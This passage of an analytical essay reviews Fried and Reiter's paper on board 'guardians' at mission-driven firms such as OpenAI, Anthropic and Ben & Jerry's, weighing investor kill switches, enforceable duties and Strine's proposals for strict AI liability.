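3. Staff and suppliers can do the company more harm than ordinary shareholders can, because it cannot operate without them. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. The note calls people in this position "superstakeholders".
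4. Guardians can resist shareholders' votes, but they cannot make researchers stay or suppliers keep supplying. If the mission threatens the value of the shares, the superstakeholders can threaten to leave, and the guardians yield.

The events of November 2023 fit this account. A sale of employee shares that closed three months later valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so the staff had a lot to lose. But the note describes its explanation of the staff's motives as speculation.

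Roberto Tallarita, the law professor who first applied the idea to AI companies, wrote in 2023 that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir go further in an article that Fried and Reiter quote, calling the influence of directors appointed to serve the public "largely symbolic" because such directors usually lack shareholders' backing or financial leverage. "Symbolic" seems too strong for OpenAI's safety committee, whose chair testified that it had twice asked for a release to be delayed. Still, one would expect short delays from guardians who can prevail only when the company loses little by giving way.

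### Why guardians might go too far

Fried and Reiter accept that all this can happen, but they think critics have overlooked the opposite danger. A company can measure profit and reward its managers for it, but nobody can write a bonus contract for benefiting humanity, so guardians have no financial reason to pursue the mission well. Investors cannot replace them either. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". Such a guardian might be too timid, but she might also be reckless or pursue a private cause in the mission's name.

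Fried and Reiter call the worst result "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. If guardians cost investors money but advance the mission, Fried and Reiter accept that the arrangement may have worked as intended.

Fried and Reiter's two examples are Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. The Ben & Jerry's directors' stand on the West Bank left the Israeli licensee with a permanent right to sell there. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman at least partly over safety. He came back, and colleagues with a reputation for caution, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, eventually left to start competing companies.

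### Two failures in three firms

Fried and Reiter count only companies in which self-appointed guardians can override investors and the mission clashes sharply with profit. That leaves Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk, as well as Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which have mission-minded owners but no outside investors.

The three firms had two failures between them, but they ran for very different lengths of time. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its conflict became public, and OpenAI went nearly five. Adding Anthropic's record and OpenAI's since 2023 brings the total to about 32 years, or one failure every 16 years. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from one every four years to one every 130. The sample is too small to show whether such guardians are a regular danger or only an occasional one.

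The definition also leaves out two bodies that look similar, the Reuters trustees and the Wall Street Journal's special committee. Neither has caused investors anything like Unilever's troubles, and the usual complaint about both is that they did too little. Fried and Reiter could reply that these bodies cannot do much damage because their powers are narrow. That is fair, but it suggests that the danger comes partly from broad or vague powers, and not only from guardians' secure tenure.

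### What went wrong at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter describe the Ben & Jerry's directors as "fully insulated" because Unilever had no right to replace them. But directors can be safe from dismissal and still have little control over what the company does. Unilever transferred the Israeli business to the licensee over the board's objections. If the merger agreement had required the board's consent to transfer part of the brand, as Thomson Reuters needs its trustees' consent to sell Reuters, the licence would probably have lapsed at the end of 2022. The directors would then have cost Unilever money but got at least some of what they wanted.

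The directors' protection was still part of the cause. If Unilever could have replaced them, they probably would not have made the announcement, and the licensee would have gone on selling under an ordinary licence. Secure seats let the directors start the conflict, and Unilever's control of the assets decided how it ended. The outcome depended on both, so drafters of a similar agreement could prevent it by changing either one.

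Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. If so, the directors' judgement mattered as well as the board's structure. The losses to investors are also hard to measure. Fried and Reiter list the resignation of Unilever's chief executive among the events of the battle, but the Reuters headline they cite for it mentions the "GSK debacle" (a failed attempt to buy another company's consumer-health business) and the arrival of an activist investor.

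Fried discloses that he worked as an expert witness but does not say which side called him. That work does not make the analysis wrong, but the paper takes firm positions on questions the parties still contest, such as whether the company's historical mission could cover the West Bank. Readers should weigh those passages with the disclosure in mind.

### Too much protection or too little support at OpenAI

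Fried and Reiter doubt that the 2023 crisis would have happened if investors had appointed OpenAI's directors. They are probably right, since directors who answered to Microsoft would have hesitated to dismiss the person its investment depended on. But such directors might also have kept a valuable chief executive even if they believed he was misleading them, though ordinary boards do dismiss chief executives they no longer trust.

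The directors may have prepared so badly because they were insulated. The Harvard note suggests that a board with no ties to shareholders, and some distance from daily work, could not anticipate how staff and Microsoft would react. A board that had to win over even a few investors beforehand would have found this out quickly.

The decision did not last because it lacked support. Even Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, signed the letter demanding that they resign. More exposure to investors would not have helped the directors hold out.

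The evidence of double trouble is also weaker at OpenAI than at Ben & Jerry's. Investors came close to disaster, but the share sale closed three months later at about the valuation discussed before the crisis. On the mission, Fried and Reiter write only that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe". Sutskever and Murati stayed for months after Altman's return and may have left for several reasons.

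### The case for a kill switch

Investors cannot write a contract that makes guardians wise, so Fried and Reiter favour letting a large majority of investors end the arrangement, as Anthropic does. They think investors are unlikely to do this when humanity really is in danger, partly because investors would fear public anger or government intervention. Investors would be more likely to act when the guardians seemed unreasonable and removing them would not look improper. Guardians would know this and avoid extreme decisions, so investors might never need to use this power. In a summary of the paper, Fried and Reiter predict that any company installing guardians in future will give its investors the same power.

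They concede that a kill switch reduces the guardians' power to pursue the mission and makes them more likely to do too little. Their paper is mainly about the risk to investors, and they say they do not know whether society is better off with fully insulated guardians at OpenAI. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies help society much, because rivals will do any profitable work the guardians refuse. If they are right, a kill switch does the public little harm, but only because the guardians were providing little protection.

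The weak point in their argument is the assumption that investors can recognise real danger. If guardians halted a model because of a test result that the company's managers disputed, investors would see a falling share price and two groups of experts disagreeing. A kill switch would give investors, who lose money from the halt, the final say on whether the guardians are being reasonable.

Fund managers would also cast many of the votes. Strine (2025) argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that institutional investors face pressure for short-term returns, while the people whose savings they manage also suffer as consumers, taxpayers and neighbours when companies cause harm. Hart and Zingales's point about responsibility also applies, but less strongly than in a takeover, because a shareholder who votes to keep the guardians still benefits from a higher share price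 if everyone else votes to abolish them.

A narrower switch could let investors dismiss guardians without letting them abolish the role or choose the replacements. OpenAI's charter has a similar rule for the company's directors. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the OpenAI Foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months, but the Foundation fills the empty seats. Fried and Reiter think this makes the power weak. That weakness is an advantage, though, if the aim is to remove a reckless director without capturing the board. The rule would work even better if an outside nominator filled the seats, because the Foundation might appoint someone similar.

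Anthropic's charter as of spring 2026 also limited the trust's power. Some board decisions could require the approval of either a particular investor-elected director or at least 61% of the board. A trust-chosen majority of four directors out of seven (57%) could therefore have blocked those decisions but not taken them alone. A private agreement listed the decisions, so outsiders could not tell how much of the trust's power the rule removed.

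### Duties that somebody can enforce

Guardians still have to decide how to use their power, whether or not there is a kill switch. Gadinis (2026) wrote in slides for a law class, "Form widens the freedom to choose. It never guarantees the choice". Another approach is to give the parent company and its directors a legal duty to the mission, and to name someone who can sue if they ignore it. Unilever made strong promises to Ben & Jerry's, but in August 2026 a judge held that the independent directors could not enforce most of them on the company's behalf.

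Under Delaware's public benefit corporation law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the mission. In an unlisted company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Anthropic was valued at $2 trillion when it listed, so 2% would have been $40 billion. Listing therefore cut the stake needed to sue by a factor of about 20,000.

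A suit would still be hard to win. An informed and disinterested director satisfies the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve the decision. OpenAI's charter also generally protects directors from paying damages if they have no personal conflict of interest. A suit might force a company to explain a decision but would rarely force the company to change it.

OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions is a clearer duty, and the charter protects them from liability for following it, which helps a director who wants to stop a release. Fried and Reiter read the 2025 conditions as letting the attorneys general intervene if the Foundation keeps company directors who act against the mission. Tallarita argued in 2024 that state attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police such duties adequately.

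The company and its long-standing shareholders can sue trustees who ignore the trust's purpose, and Anthropic could have given the same right to a university or a charity. Fried and Reiter might object that this would create another guardian who answers to nobody, but the university or charity could only bring a case, and a judge would decide it.

### Changing what people earn from caution

The Harvard note tries to deal with the staff and suppliers directly. It suggests that a company could issue more shares to employees who met safety goals and fewer if accidents happened. Measurement is difficult because whoever scores the goals has great influence over pay, and research the note cites finds that executives nearly always meet comparable environmental and social targets. The note therefore suggests giving the scoring to an outside body like Anthropic's trust. Another problem is that these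 awards usually pay out after three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear.

The company could also raise money through unusual debt and pay people in cash. Legal scholars have proposed bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and low-interest loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Either way, staff and investors who push the company away from its mission reduce the value of their own shares. But lenders would have to accept a poor return, and AI companies need far more money than they are likely to offer.

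Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wants to rely mainly on outside rules. He points out that shareholders in tobacco, asbestos, opioid and leaded petrol companies often made a profit without the companies ever paying for all the damage. He would start with strict liability for AI, so that a company pays for harm its system causes even if nobody can prove carelessness. Not understanding the system would be no defence. Later, a company might escape liability by showing with reliable evidence that its system was safer than human decisions alone.

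He would also stop companies from using subsidiaries to avoid liability. Courts would look up the chain of ownership until they found an entity with human managers and enough money to pay. If even the top company could not pay, its individual investors would have to. That is a radical change, because limited liability normally protects shareholders from losing more than they invested.

Strine's approach would reduce the conflict that both sides of the guardian debate take for granted. If an unsafe release cost investors as much as everyone else, staff with shares would have less reason to push for it, and guardians would need to overrule investors less often. But courts award damages after the harm, and losses from a large enough catastrophe could exceed everything a company and its investors own. For risks of that size, Tallarita, whom the note quotes, wants controls like those governments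 apply to nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

### What would tell the two views apart

A few calm years at OpenAI would not settle the argument, because both sides expect them. Fried and Reiter predict calm in the short run for largely the same reasons given in the drift argument: the new directors were probably chosen to behave differently, rivals have caught up, and engineers could take a cancelled project elsewhere. The two forecasts differ about the long run, when today's directors have gone, and about what follows an open conflict.

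| Situation | If guardians tend to give way | If guardians tend to overreach |
|---|---|---|
| New people replace the current guardians | Little change, because staff and suppliers apply the same pressure | More risk of a sudden fight, perhaps over an issue nobody foresaw |
| Guardians block a very profitable release | Rare, and they retreat once staff or suppliers threaten to leave | They hold out, and the risky work continues elsewhere with less care |
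| A company has a kill switch | Little difference, because guardians were already yielding | Fewer open fights than at companies without one |
| Staff hold fewer shares | Guardians resist more often | Little difference |

The effect of kill switches will be hard to test, because companies that adopt them may differ in other ways, and a guardian who backs down quietly leaves no public record. Staff shareholdings may give a better test. Anthropic's employees can now expect to sell shares on a public market, and OpenAI's may be able to soon. The drift argument would gain support if guardians became bolder as staff depended less on the share price. But wealthy employees can also afford to resign, which might make their threat to leave more credible.

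If guardians with published test results and some staff support blocked a valuable product and kept their seats, and the danger did not simply move to a rival, that would count against both the view that protected guardians do too little and the view that they do too much.
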